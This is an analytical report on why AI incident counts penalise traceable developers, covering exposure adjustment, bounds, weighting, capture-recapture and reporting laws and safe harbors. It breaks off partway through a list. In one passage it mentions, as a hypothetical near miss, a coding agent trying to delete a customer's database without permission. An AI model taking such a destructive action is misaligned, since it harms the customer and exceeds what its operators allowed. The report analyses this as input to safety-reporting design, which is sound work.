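In October 2026, OpenAI extended its provenance signals to text in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act. It had never before applied the watermark to ordinary ChatGPT text, so in 2024 it withheld a signal rather than removing one. This case also fits the economic models best in one respect, because OpenAI acted when the law required it to.

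### Signals that developers kept or strengthened

Several companies with high harm counts have strengthened their provenance signals, which suggests that the counts don't strongly discourage traceability. OpenAI made its images easier to trace by adopting SynthID in May 2026. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (20 March 2026) that every commit by Copilot's coding agent would link to a full record of the session that produced it. Investigators with access to the record can see why the agent made a change, which could help them determine whether Copilot was responsible for a flaw.

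GitHub said the links would help with code review and audits. Business customers may pay for that, so the benefit could exceed the added liability. Customer demand would also explain why Microsoft strengthened the agent's signal in March and withdrew the editor's credits soon afterwards. A company that assigns a task to an agent wants to know what it did, but a programmer who accepts a spelling correction sees no need for a record.

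Anthropic is the most useful test case, because Claude Code had the highest count in the Georgia Tech tracker in March 2026 and Zhao had publicly linked this to its signature. The company could have turned the signature off by default and said that users had asked for the change. According to VelvetShark's update of 8 November, Claude Code still signed every commit it helped to make and named the model. The count may have been too obscure to drive away any customers, and the signature also advertises the product to anyone who reads the commit. Court judgments that made Anthropic pay for each traced flaw would give it a much stronger reason to turn the signature off than a university's list has.

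## Correcting counts for exposure and for unidentified systems

Researchers can try to correct harm counts, although they can't make developers keep their provenance signals. They can divide each developer's recorded harms by how much its systems are used, as transport and health researchers routinely do. They can also estimate how many of the unidentified cases involve each developer's systems, but these estimates are much less reliable.

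### The monitoring framework

Mengesha and colleagues, who estimated how often chatbots respond badly to people at risk of self-harm, designed their method to separate more dangerous systems from more heavily used ones. The analyst begins by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to the harm.
- Risk event: the harm to be counted.
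- Timeframe: the period of observation.

An analyst studying coding tools might ask, "Among public commits that Claude Code helped to write (subject) and that reached a project's main branch (opportunity), how many introduced a flaw that later received a public advisory (risk event) in each calendar year (timeframe)?" This wording sets the denominator as commits on main branches before anyone has seen the results, so the analyst can't switch to users or lines of code to get a more striking answer.

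The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence for each:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied by the US share |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | A panel's estimate of attempted scams |
| 4 | Too weak for an estimate | None; the analyst abstains |

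The weaker of the two grades determines the confidence in the result. An analyst should abstain if experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as from 1,000 harms to more than 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding, because it shows where data are missing. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a weak denominator, which covered everyone who might be targeted instead of the people criminals had tried to deceive.

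If there is enough evidence, the analyst compares the change in exposure with the change in harm per unit of exposure. "Escalating" means harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing. "Mitigating" means use is growing while harm per use is steady or falling. "Concentrating" means use is shrinking while harm per use is rising, and "receding" means both are falling.

In the self-harm study, relevant conversations tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the estimated harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend was "mitigating" even though total harm had grown. Mengesha and colleagues also simulated errors in their estimates, assuming that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The trend was "mitigating" in 58.6% of simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6% and "escalating" in 9.8%.

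This evidence is weaker than it seems because the harm and exposure estimates are not independent. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by failure rates from OpenAI's tests, so dividing harm by exposure just gives an average of those rates. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore shows that newer OpenAI models did better on OpenAI's tests, but it provides no separate evidence about other chatbots.

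The framework works best for following one kind of harm over time, because a constant bias cancels out. Suppose a database names developer A in 90% of its cases and B in 10%. If both cause 50% more harm the next year, A's count might rise from 36 to 54 and B's from 4 to 6. Both trends are correct, but comparing the two companies' counts is as misleading as before.

Even the trend is wrong if traceability changes between the two periods. If B adopted a watermark that raised its identification rate from 10% to 40%, its count would quadruple with no change in harm. An analyst who assumed that reporting was constant would conclude that B's systems were causing more harm, when they had only become easier to identify.

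### Exposure proxies and late reports

Usage figures are rarely public, so researchers often need a substitute. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used miles driven as the exposure measure for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. No such record exists for deepfakes, so they counted the stars that users had given eight major open-source deepfake projects on GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for people losing interest.

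Raw counts of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for exposure and for Google searches for "deepfake", the main break in the series came earlier, in March 2022.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, though. A star is a bookmark, so someone can star a program without running it, or use it to make many deepfakes without starring it. Stars are even less suitable for comparing companies, because a commercial generator with no public code has none.

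Correcting an individual developer's count for publicity would also be risky. A researcher could adjust OpenAI's count for the number of Google searches for "OpenAI", but some people search for the company because its product has just harmed someone. The adjustment could then remove real harms from the count along with the effect of publicity.

Reports also arrive late, which makes recent months look safer than they were. The average delay in Abraham's data on self-driving cars was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Researchers can use past cases to estimate what share of incidents is usually reported within a given time, then scale up recent counts accordingly, a method called nowcasting. If 60% of incidents usually reach the database within three months, 12 incidents from the latest quarter imply a final total of about 20.

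Traceability could affect these delays. Suppose A and B each cause 60 recorded harms in a year. A watermark identifies A at once, so 57 of its cases are attributed to it by December. Investigators need months to identify B's software, so only 30 of its cases are attributed to it by then. Correcting each developer's count for its own delays would restore both counts to 60, whereas applying a single correction to all developers would leave A with nearly twice B's total. Neither method would recover cases in which nobody ever identifies the developer.

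### Two denominators, two rankings

Georgia Tech's tracker had confirmed 74 vulnerabilities from AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. Intelligibberish attributes 49 of them to Claude Code and 15 to GitHub Copilot. Two of the studies that counted commits by these tools could supply denominators, but they give opposite rankings.

| Measure | Claude Code | Copilot | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws per 100,000 commits, using 141,034 and 27,179 commits from Horikawa and colleagues | 34.7 | 55.2 | Copilot |
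| Flaws per million changed lines in the same commits | 0.55 | 0.69 | Copilot |
| Flaws per 100,000 commits, using 850,157 and 1,127,201 commits from Khosravani and Mockus | 5.8 | 1.3 | Claude Code |

Every row uses the same 64 flaws. Copilot's rate is about 1.6 times Claude Code's with the first pair of commit counts, but Claude Code's rate is more than four times Copilot's with the second pair.

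None of these rates measures safety, because the flaws and the commits come from different sets of projects. Horikawa and colleagues studied 1,226 active repositories created before 29 March 2020. The Georgia Tech team looked for flaws in any public project with a suitable advisory. About 20 of the team's 74 cases come from OpenClaw, which is too new to be in Horikawa's sample.

The commit and vulnerability counts also cover different periods. Horikawa's commit data run from June 2025 to August 2026, five months past the end of the vulnerability count. The Khosravani and Mockus snapshot dates from October 2025, but 56 of the 74 vulnerabilities became public between January and March 2026, and some were in code written after the snapshot. If Claude Code's use grew faster than Copilot's that winter, the snapshot's commit counts exaggerate Claude Code's vulnerabilities per commit relative to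 Copilot's.

The studies also differ in which commits they count. Horikawa and colleagues included only commits on each project's main branch. Copilot's coding agent typically works in pull requests, which maintainers may reject or squash into a single commit. The larger census probably includes many of the agent's intermediate or rejected commits, which would make Copilot look safer, since code that never enters a project can't cause a vulnerability in it. Both studies count commits by Copilot's agent but leave out almost all of Copilot's inline suggestions, so neither rate covers the whole product.

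Chance could explain Copilot's higher rate in the first row. If the two tools were equally likely to introduce a flaw, Copilot would average about 10 of the 64 and have 15 or more about 8% of the time. Claude Code's higher rate in the last row is far too large to be due to chance, but the mismatches could still explain it.

Zhao told The Register that Claude Code had more than 15 million commits on GitHub, which would mean at most 0.33 flaws per 100,000 commits. Claude Code's possible rates therefore differ by a factor of more than 100, depending only on whose commits are counted. The article has no equivalent figure for Copilot.

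The choice matters less for broad trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares its index of AI incidents, which rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, with a usage index that rose 19-fold. The ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20% of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one data series puts the ratio at between 11% and 31% of that level, so it fell in every case, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

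A ranking of companies would be less stable, because each company's usage differs in its own way. According to the same study, Google's counts of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) are inflated because Google runs AI on every search. Dividing incidents by tokens would therefore make Google look safer than dividing them by chatbot users would.

### Crash reports and rates per mile

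Road safety has better data. Since 2021, the Standing General Order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by car insurers, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

Companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but the threshold depends on the kind of system. For an automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, they must report crashes that cause certain levels of property damage or injury. For driver assistance, which a human has to supervise, they must report a crash only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was hit. A collision that only dents a door could therefore count against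 a robotaxi company but not against a maker of driver-assistance software.

Even when reporting is mandatory, a crash can be counted more than once, because NHTSA warns that it can't always match several reports of the same crash. It has since stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, so a fall in reports after that change would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

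NHTSA also does not adjust its counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. A company with 10,000 cars would likely report more crashes than one with 100. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, examined 1,493 crashes in which an automated driving system had been engaged, and said the results were descriptive and were not claims about safety.

To judge safety from crash counts, researchers also need mileage and a benchmark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel. In 2025, its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million such miles with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

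Waymo produced that comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public. The human benchmark is harder to get right because Waymo has to report minor collisions, whereas human drivers often settle them without calling the police. If police records contain only two-thirds of the injury crashes that humans cause, 100 real crashes appear as 67. Without an adjustment, a robotaxi fleet with 80 injury crashes over the same distance would look more dangerous than human drivers when it was safer. Serious injuries are a better basis for comparison because the police are likely to record most of them.

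Crash data for driver-assistance systems have a problem much closer to the traceability penalty. NHTSA explains that cars differ widely in how much crash data they record and whether they can send it to the manufacturer. Private individuals own most of these cars, so a manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner reports it.

Suppose two manufacturers' systems each cover a billion miles and have 100 reportable crashes. The first company's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of 90 crashes and reports them. The second company relies on owners to tell it about crashes, so it learns of 20 and reports those. Even after adjusting for mileage, the company with the better data connection appears 4.5 times as dangerous, with 9 recorded crashes per 100 million miles compared with 2.

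Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which is built from news stories, with California's mandatory reports to test whether it tracks real crashes. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12. Shifting the database's figures by up to six months to allow for late reports didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

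They also divided the news-based count by California mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that growing use was hiding an improvement. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the incident data were not limited to California. News reports also matched actual collisions poorly, so the trend may reflect news coverage more than driving.

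### What remains after division

Dividing the formula for a developer's recorded count by exposure gives:

recorded harms per use = harm rate × detection rate × identification rate × recording rate

Correcting for exposure does not remove the effect of the identification rate, so the nine-to-one gap between the equally safe developers A and B would remain even if the usage figures were perfectly accurate.

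Dividing signed flaws by signed commits avoids this if signed and unsigned work are equally risky. Both commit counts in the table above approximate that denominator, although the signatures used to find the commits were not identical to those used to find the flaws.

Better usage data can make the distortion worse if they cover more of the product than the harm count does. Suppose the coding agent, the likely source of Copilot's 15 recorded flaws, writes 10% of Copilot's code. Dividing the 15 flaws by all of Copilot's code would give an apparent flaw rate one-tenth of the agent's, because the denominator would include inline suggestions, whose flaws cannot be counted.

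### Bounds on Claude Code's share

Instead of guessing who caused the unidentified cases, a researcher can calculate the lowest and highest share that a developer could have. For the lowest share, none of the unidentified cases belong to the developer. For the highest, all of them do:

lowest share = identified cases ÷ all cases

highest share = (identified cases + unidentified cases) ÷ all cases

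With 74 identified cases, 49 of them Claude Code's, the estimate of 400 to 700 cases in total that Zhao gave Infosecurity Magazine leads to these bounds:

| Total vulnerabilities | Unidentified | Claude Code's lowest share | Claude Code's highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 326 | 12% | 94% |
| 700 | 626 | 7% | 96% |

Claude Code has 66% of the identified cases, but its share of all cases could be almost anything. The data don't establish that it caused more vulnerabilities than Copilot. Copilot has 34 fewer identified cases, so its total would be higher if it caused at least 35 more of the unidentified flaws than Claude Code did.

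These bounds assume that all 74 identifications are correct and that Zhao's total is about right. Narrowing them would require more information about the 326 unidentified flaws, ideally from a random sample. If researchers investigated 50 of those flaws and found that Claude Code had written 20, its estimated share of all 400 would be 45%. Allowing for sampling error, the range would shrink from 12–94% to about 35–56%.

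Those 326 flaws are an estimate, so there is no list of them to sample from. The actual flaws are scattered among thousands of advisories that mostly concern human mistakes. OpenClaw would be a practical place to start because it has about 280 unconfirmed advisories and its programmers may remember which tools they used. The answers would apply only to OpenClaw, though, and people who had deleted the traces might not want to help.

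General incident databases are better suited to sampling because they list many cases whose developer is unknown. Investigators could take a random sample of anonymous deepfakes and try to identify the generators. They would probably fail in many cases, mostly those involving tools that leave no mark. They would have to count these cases as unidentified when calculating the bounds, because dropping them from the sample would bring back the original bias.

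### Weighting by identification rate

If researchers knew each developer's identification rate, they could correct its count directly:

estimated harms = identified harms ÷ identification rate

A developer with 45 identified harms and an identification rate of 90% would have an estimated 50 harms in total, and so would a developer with 5 identified harms and a rate of 10%. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. Each identified case also represents similar cases that were missed.

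Suppose people can identify 60% of Claude Code's flaws. Its 49 recorded cases then represent about 82. Copilot's estimate depends on its own rate:

| Copilot's identification rate | Copilot's estimated flaws | Tool with more flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | Claude Code |
| 30% | 50 | Claude Code |
| 18% | 83 | Copilot, narrowly |
| 10% | 150 | Copilot |

Nobody knows these rates. Khosravani and Mockus found signed Claude commits in 63.6% of the projects with Claude configuration files, but a project counts as signed even if only one of its thousands of commits is signed. Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the confirmed one, which implies an average identification rate of 10–20% across all tools. Applying that average to every tool would multiply every count by the same factor and leave Claude Code's share at 66%.

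Researchers could measure identification rates by asking a few hundred programmers to record which tool they used for each commit, then checking how many of those commits carried a recognisable signature. Volunteers who keep such records may be less likely than other programmers to delete trailers, so the study would probably overestimate the rates. It would also have to cover flawed commits in particular, since people might hide an AI tool's involvement more often in hurried work.

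Weighting is least reliable for tools that are rarely identified, whose counts require the most correction. If a tool has 5 identified cases and an assumed identification rate of 10%, the estimate is 50 cases. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate should be 100. Chance could also easily have produced 3 or 8 identified cases instead of 5. For a tool with no identified cases, the estimate is zero whatever the identification rate, even if the tool has caused hundreds of flaws.

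### Capture-recapture

Biologists have a way to estimate a population without knowing in advance how many animals they miss. They might catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500. Researchers can do the same with two lists of harms:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both lists

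This requires that the population stays the same, that researchers can tell when two records describe the same case, and that being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other. Every case must also have some chance of appearing on each list, ideally the same chance as every other case.

Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code commits in two ways. The search by account found 28,154 commits, the search by trailers and other messages found about 844,000, and 21,971 appeared in both. The message search therefore found 78% of the commits found by account. If it also found 78% of all Claude Code commits, the total would be about 1.08 million, roughly 230,000 more than the two searches found together.

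That total would still leave out most of the commits that matter here. Programmers who turn off attribution and commit under their own names appear on neither list, so the estimate would be the same whether there were a thousand of them or a million. It covers only the commits that carry a recognisable mark, rather than all the commits Claude Code wrote.

Incident lists often overlap more than independent lists would because they share sources. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, so a lawsuit against a famous company will probably appear in both, while a harm that nobody reported will appear in neither. The large overlap makes the lists seem nearly complete, so an estimate of total incidents based on it is too low. The error is probably worst for obscure developers, because the harms their systems cause rarely make the news.

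Other lists overlap too little for the formula to give a reliable estimate. OpenAI's Codex usually delivers its work through pull requests, and a search of pull requests found it in 84,704 projects. Khosravani and Mockus found Codex commits in 102 projects, 37 of which were also on the pull-request list. With these counts, the formula gives an estimate of about 234,000 projects. But the true number could be far lower, because the overlap is small partly because maintainers often remove Codex's signature when they merge its pull requests, and partly because the searches cover different periods.

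With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the links between them, but they still can't count harms that no list could have included. To compare developers, they also need each list to name the developer, so they exclude cases with no identified developer before they begin the calculation.

### Usage data as a further disclosure

Developers have the best data for most of these corrections. OpenAI knows how many conversations its users have, and Google knows the same for Gemini. Outsiders rely on web traffic, surveys and whatever the companies choose to publish. Publishing usage data is therefore another form of transparency, along with marking outputs and reporting harms.

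Publishing usage figures can help a company with a high harm count. Suppose three chatbot companies each have 40 recorded harms. The first had 400 million conversations, the second 100 million and the third 20 million, but only the first publishes its figure. It can show that its rate is low, at one recorded harm per 10 million conversations, while the others' rates remain unknown. The third company has the most reason to keep its usage secret, because its rate is 20 times the first company's.

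Companies can also choose the denominator that makes their harm rate look lowest. A company with many casual users would prefer harms per user, and one whose models produce very long answers would prefer harms per token. Comparisons are fair only if every company reports the same measure for the same period, with the same products included.

Data on identification rates could have the opposite effect from data on usage. Anthropic could probably estimate what share of Claude Code's commits carry its trailer, which researchers need for weighting. If Anthropic published a rate of 60%, researchers would raise Claude Code's count from 49 to about 82. A rival with 15 recorded flaws and no published rate would stay at 15, unless researchers guessed its rate.

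## Safe harbors, mandates and other rules that could reward traceability

The law can make traceability less of a disadvantage for developers in two ways. It can offer a safe harbor, which reduces or cancels penalties for companies that meet certain conditions, such as prompt reporting. It can also require every developer to report harms or mark its outputs, so that developers who stay hidden are breaking the law.

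### When a developer would report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled offenders who can either confess and pay a reduced penalty or stay silent and risk the full one. An offender who cares only about the expected cost confesses if

reduced penalty ≤ chance of detection × full penalty

A uniform discount for reporting harmful failures attracts the developers that are already traceable. Suppose the full penalty for a failure is $10 million, and a developer that reports it pays $3 million. A developer with an 80% chance of getting caught expects to pay $8 million if it stays silent, so it reports. One with a 20% chance expects to pay $2 million if it stays silent, so it doesn't report.

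In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, every offender is equally likely to get caught. The authorities can then set the penalty for offenders who confess equal to the expected penalty for those who don't. Everyone confesses, offending is no more attractive than before, and the authorities save the cost of investigating those who confess.

*Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) drops the assumption that all offenders are equally likely to be caught. Under the best scheme, only offenders with a high risk of getting caught report, and the scheme helps by lowering penalties that were too high for them. Suppose each failure does $4 million of harm and, without a discount for reporting, a traceable developer expects to pay $8 million and a hidden one $2 million. If the penalty for those who report were $4 million,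 the traceable developer would report and pay for exactly the harm it did, while the hidden one would not report and would still expect to pay $2 million.

A discount for self-reporting also makes removing provenance signals less profitable. Without the discount, a developer that cut its chance of getting caught from 80% to 20% would save an average of $6 million per failure. If it could report the failure and pay $3 million, hiding would save it only $1 million on average. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) makes the general point that people who report themselves don't spend money on avoiding detection.

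At a reporting price of $2 million, the developer would gain nothing by hiding, but it would pay for only half of the harm. Raising the full penalty to $20 million would solve this in theory. The hidden developer would then expect to pay $4 million if it stayed silent, so a reporting price of $4 million would be low enough for both developers to report, and each would pay for the harm it does. In practice, developers can pay only so much. One with a 2% chance of getting caught would need to face a $200 million penalty, which a hobbyist who has retrained an open model couldn't pay.

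Kaplow and Shavell also recommend larger discounts for people who confess when the police have little evidence. That could backfire with AI developers, because they partly control how much evidence exists. If each developer could report itself and pay only the penalty it already expected, the traceable one would pay $8 million and the hidden one $2 million. Both would report, but hiding would still save $6 million in penalties, the same as without any discount.

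Reports also cost money to process. Suppose an investigation costs the authorities $50,000, and handling a report or collecting a penalty after an investigation costs $5,000. If the authorities would otherwise investigate 20% of cases, each report saves them an average of $6,000. If they would investigate only 5%, each report costs them an average of $2,250 extra. Rewarding reports of every trivial chatbot error would therefore probably be wasteful.

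A developer also can't report a harm it doesn't know about. A company that hosts a chatbot can search its logs, but the maker of a downloadable model may learn of a harm only from the news, if at all.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

US aviation has had a safe harbor for reporting since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, started the programme and then asked the space agency NASA to run it, because people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

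1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else tells NASA about a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it does, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
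5. NASA warns the FAA of urgent hazards and publishes what it learns.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still act on a violation that it discovers in some other way. The receipt then protects the reporter from a fine or a suspended licence, on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
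- The person reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and reports it a week later. If the FAA finds the flight on radar, it can record a violation, but the pilot keeps their licence. The pilot loses almost nothing by reporting, so it makes sense even when the chance of getting caught is tiny. People with so little chance of getting caught would not report if doing so cost $3 million.

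The programme can be this generous because it excludes accidents. Few of the reports it protects involve an injured person who might need them as evidence.

Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that NASA's reporting programme has received more than 2 million reports, and that these revealed hazards no other source had. That is good evidence that the programme produces useful reports, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the programme's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

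A similar system at the Federal Railroad Administration, also run by NASA, failed. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI companies may behave more like the railroads than the airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical details and have almost no labour unions, which help to run another of the FAA's reporting programmes.

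An AI version could begin with near misses, such as when a coding agent tries to delete a customer's database but lacks permission. There may be plenty to learn from these. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

A safe harbor for near misses could still protect negligent developers. The FAA's conditions guard against this, but the five-year rule would not suit large AI developers. A company with hundreds of millions of users would almost certainly have some violation on its record, so it would lose protection for everything else. Applying the rule to each fault separately would be better. A company would then be protected the first time it reported a fault, but not if it left the fault unrepaired and reported it again six months later.

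### Patient-safety privilege

Hospital errors often injure people, so a safe harbor for hospitals has to leave victims with enough evidence to sue. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can send reports and analyses of errors to outside bodies called patient safety organisations, which study them. This material is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover medical records or other information that exists separately from this material.

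Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. The patient can obtain the medical record and question the nurse. But the patient can't obtain the analysis the hospital prepared for its patient safety organisation, in which it found that two similar bottles stood side by side and the same mix-up had happened twice before. The record may be enough to prove the error, but the analysis would have helped prove that the hospital should have prevented it.

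An AI law could divide the evidence in the same way. A victim could still obtain the conversation, the model version and any safety flags from routine monitoring, but not the analysis that the developer later sent to a safety body. Under such a law, Adam Raine's parents could still have used OpenAI's flags if its software produced them during the conversations. Companies would be tempted to classify all their monitoring as safety analysis, so the law would have to explicitly exclude records of ordinary operation from the privilege.

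The evidence that protecting incident reports from legal discovery increases reporting is weak. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports with this protection, but that figure measures stated intentions rather than actual reporting.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. A legal privilege for such reports might therefore help hospitals learn from their errors without letting anyone rank them by safety. The same would probably be true of AI developers.

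### Incident-reporting laws for AI

AI laws in the EU, California and New York require some developers to report serious incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report to the EU's AI Office. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has to combine or publish the reports. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

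The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

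They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and this requirement could reproduce the traceability penalty in the official figures. If a database names one developer in 36 cases and an equally harmful rival in 4, the developer will find 36 cases to consider reporting and the rival only 4.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

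| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Annual anonymised summaries | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California deadlines and the date of the state's first summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the public-records exemption.

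Both laws leave out most of the harms that appear in incident databases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, would not reach that threshold. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition in California's law excludes disinformation and discrimination.

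Because the reports are secret, journalists can't use them to rank companies, so a developer that reports honestly avoids one source of bad publicity. But outsiders also can't use them to check whether the public rankings are wrong. Even if the reports were published in full, readers couldn't compare incident rates, because nothing requires developers to say how much people use their models. New York's reporting form has to cover only the incident's date, a description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

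### Who receives the report

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven design choices, and New York's law differs from the aviation programme on nearly all of them:

| Design choice | NASA's aviation programme | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from mistakes | Government oversight |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, to NASA | Frontier developers and the public, to a state financial regulator |
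| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| Stage of harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly severe harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | The state knows the developer, the public doesn't |
| After the report | Warnings and research | Possible referral to other agencies, annual summary |

The most important difference for a developer is who can read the report. NASA keeps reporters' names from the FAA unless there has been an accident or a crime. New York's regulator must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. The state's law gives victims no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing rights, and its reporting rules don't bar the use of reports in court.

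A developer might therefore stay silent. Suppose a report would raise the developer's expected damages by $5 million, the fine for not reporting is $1 million, and the state has a 50% chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected fine for staying silent is then $0.5 million. This leaves out the extra damages and lost trust that could follow if the concealment were discovered.

Mandatory reporting can still work. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. These results are better evidence than a count of reports because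 they measure harm to consumers. They also show that the effect of a reporting law depends heavily on how it defines a reportable incident.

### A hybrid system and the fear of lawsuits

Wei and Heim doubt that one system can serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. In the longer version of their paper (Wei and Heim, 2025), they suggest a confidential system for learning alongside a public complaints system that could lead to audits.

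In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET also proposes mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others, and an easy way for the public and journalists to report. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

The public channel and the investigators matter most for traceability. Developers with good logs would probably file most of the company reports, but the public could also report an anonymous deepfake or a chatbot with no visible brand. Investigators with the power to demand records could then trace some of these harms to developers that had reported nothing. Without them, extra public reports would mostly add to the cases in which no developer is identified.

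Wider coverage can make a reporting system fairly complete. Wei and Heim's longer version cites a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. AI harms are harder to count than bird strikes, which usually leave physical evidence and always involve an aircraft whose owner the airline knows.

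Industry's main objection to incident reporting is the risk of lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that reporting could lead to litigation and that broad requirements could produce a lot of useless information. The Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a national database, replied that taking part would help companies prove in court that they had acted reasonably.

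That reply works best for a company that reported a fault and repaired it quickly. If it reported the fault and did nothing, the report would help the victim prove what the company knew. Wei and Heim note that companies worried about lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting law could therefore reduce traceability unless it also specified which records companies must keep.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. This differs from the traceability penalty because the blame falls on the whole industry. Official figures that named developers and included usage data could help with both problems, but the anonymous summaries in California and New York will help with neither.

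### Conditional immunity in the RISE bill

A US Senate bill from June 2025 would reward developers for publishing information about their products. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE bill, would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish three things:

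- A model card, which describes the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards.
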